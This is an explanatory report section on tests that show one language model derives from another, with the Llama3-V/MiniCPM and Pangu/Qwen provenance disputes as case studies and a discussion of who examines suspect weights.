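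Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) proposed a test for this in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. A layer's neurons have no natural order, and the random starting weights decide which neuron ends up in which position. If two teams train models separately, neuron 17 in one model should be no more similar to neuron 17 in the other than to any other neuron in the same layer. The test measures how similar the neurons are position by position, then shuffles one model's neurons and measures again. If the models were trained separately, the original order has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring higher than all of 99 shuffles, whatever data the two teams used. More shuffles can give stronger evidence that the models are related.

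The researchers identified every pair with a shared origin among the 210 possible pairs of 21 open models. A thief could defeat this version of the test by shuffling the neurons before release, so a second version first matches neurons by their behaviour. It gives no exact probability, but it can find copied parts, and the researchers used it to trace how Meta had pruned Llama 3.1 8B to make the starting point for Llama 3.2 3B.

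*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of false accusations among these methods. Its method, which aligns the two models' dimensions and then compares their weight matrices, correctly classified all 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs. The related pairs included models with up to 5.5 trillion tokens of further training, pruned models, and "upcycled" models, which are expanded by copying existing layers into several parallel parts. Finding no errors in 90 unrelated pairs is still compatible with a false-accusation rate of about 3%. At that rate, an owner who screened 10,000 public models could accuse 300 innocent developers, so a match found by screening many models needs stronger evidence than a match with a model already under suspicion.

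These tests need the suspect's weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for owners who can only query the suspect, based on the order of the training data. Language models retain data from late in training slightly better than data from early in training. If the owner shuffled the data at random, only a model descended from theirs should show a pattern of retention that follows that order. The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models, and in all but six the probability of the pattern arising by chance was around one in 100 million or less. The owner needs a record of the order and a way to estimate the probability the suspect assigns to each text.

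### MiniCPM and Llama3-V

In late May 2024, three students in California released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images, and said they had trained it for under $500. Within days, people on GitHub pointed out that its code and settings, apart from some changed names, closely matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a recent model from the Chinese company ModelBest and researchers at Tsinghua University.

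The developers of Llama3-V first replied that they had used only MiniCPM's tokenizer, the component that splits text into units. The MiniCPM team responded by testing Llama3-V on an ability they had not announced, reading characters from ancient bamboo strips held at Tsinghua. They had trained their own model to do this with images they had scanned and labelled themselves, so outsiders could not have prepared for the test. Llama3-V could also read the characters.

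The MiniCPM team tested both models on 1,000 of these images and reported that the answers were identical 87% of the time, while other pairs of comparable models never agreed. Llama3-V made 236 mistakes and MiniCPM made 194, and 182 of these were common to both. The team also found that the differences between the two models' weights looked like random noise of a single strength. When they added such noise to their own model, it behaved like Llama3-V.

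Two of the three students then apologised publicly and withdrew the model. They said the third had written the code and that they had failed to check whether it was original.

The bamboo test is strong evidence of descent because the training data were private and the two models shared errors, which are much harder to explain than shared right answers. On its own, the test could not rule out that someone had trained a different model on MiniCPM's answers, although nobody outside the team had reason to ask it about bamboo strips. The comparison of weights makes copying a much more likely explanation. Neither result could show which of the students knew about the copying. The case was also easier than most this section is concerned with, because nobody had adapted the copy to a new task. MiniCPM's weights were public, so the complaint was about credit and licence terms rather than a leak.

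### Qwen and Pangu

At the end of June 2025, Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion parameters. A few days later, an anonymous group called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub claiming that Huawei had derived the model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B by upcycling and further training.

HonestAGI measured how widely the weights vary in each attention layer, which gives each model a curve from the first layer to the last. The curves for Pangu and Qwen had a correlation of 0.927, higher than for any other pair in the paper. The group argued that further training leaves this pattern largely intact.

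Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied the claim. It said it had not built the model by further training another company's, that the architecture contained its own innovations, and that it had trained the model on Huawei's Ascend chips. It acknowledged using some open-source code and said it had followed the licences. Someone who claimed to be on the Pangu team replied on GitHub that the same method gave correlations of 0.84 to 0.87 for other pairs, such as Baichuan 2 and Qwen. An anonymous author who claimed to work on Pangu then alleged that colleagues had reused Qwen models, but outsiders could not verify this allegation. The original accusation did not come from Alibaba.

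HonestAGI's correlation of 0.927 justified a closer look but could not prove copying, because smooth curves often correlate strongly by accident. The sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 2, 4, 5 have a correlation of 0.99, although all they share is that both rise. Separately trained models often have similar trends from layer to layer because developers use similar designs and training methods. If the GitHub reply is right, unrelated models commonly score above 0.8, so 0.927 is only somewhat unusual.

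Copyright notices naming the Qwen team in Pangu's published code don't settle the question either, because developers often reuse another project's code to run a model they trained themselves. Both sets of weights were public, so an independent examiner could get better evidence by matching the neurons of the two models and comparing the result with those from many unrelated pairs. Huawei could also show an outside examiner its training records and early checkpoints. Even proof that Pangu came from Qwen would not have shown theft, since Alibaba had released Qwen 2.5 14B under a licence that allows others to modify it and sell the result if they keep the required notices.

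### Who examines the suspect, and who acts on the result

Both disputes were about models that anyone could download. A thief who adapts a stolen model has good reason to keep the weights private and offer only the model's answers through a service, or to use the model internally, where the owner may never learn that it exists. The tests that work best on adapted models need the weights, so the owner cannot use them unless someone can order the thief to hand the weights over. Jiang and colleagues assume that this is possible, and that a court or a copyright judge examines both models and the secret evidence set.

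The examiner also has to guard against a dishonest accuser. Liu, Zhang and colleagues showed in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) that an accuser can craft inputs that make an innocent model appear to carry the accuser's mark. Recording the secret inputs with a third party in advance doesn't fully solve this, because adversarial examples made with one model often fool others trained for the same task. The examiner could generate the test inputs personally, or check how the accuser made them and try them on unrelated models.

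A match shows at most that one model descends from another. The owner must still show that the other party had no right to use it, and the law on whether copyright protects model weights is unsettled in many countries. Contracts and trade-secret law may help if the owner can show who took the files, but fine-tuned weights don't contain that information. The students behind Llama3-V withdrew their model under public pressure, without a court order. The same evidence would put much less pressure on an anonymous thief, and the owner gets it only after the stolen model is in use.
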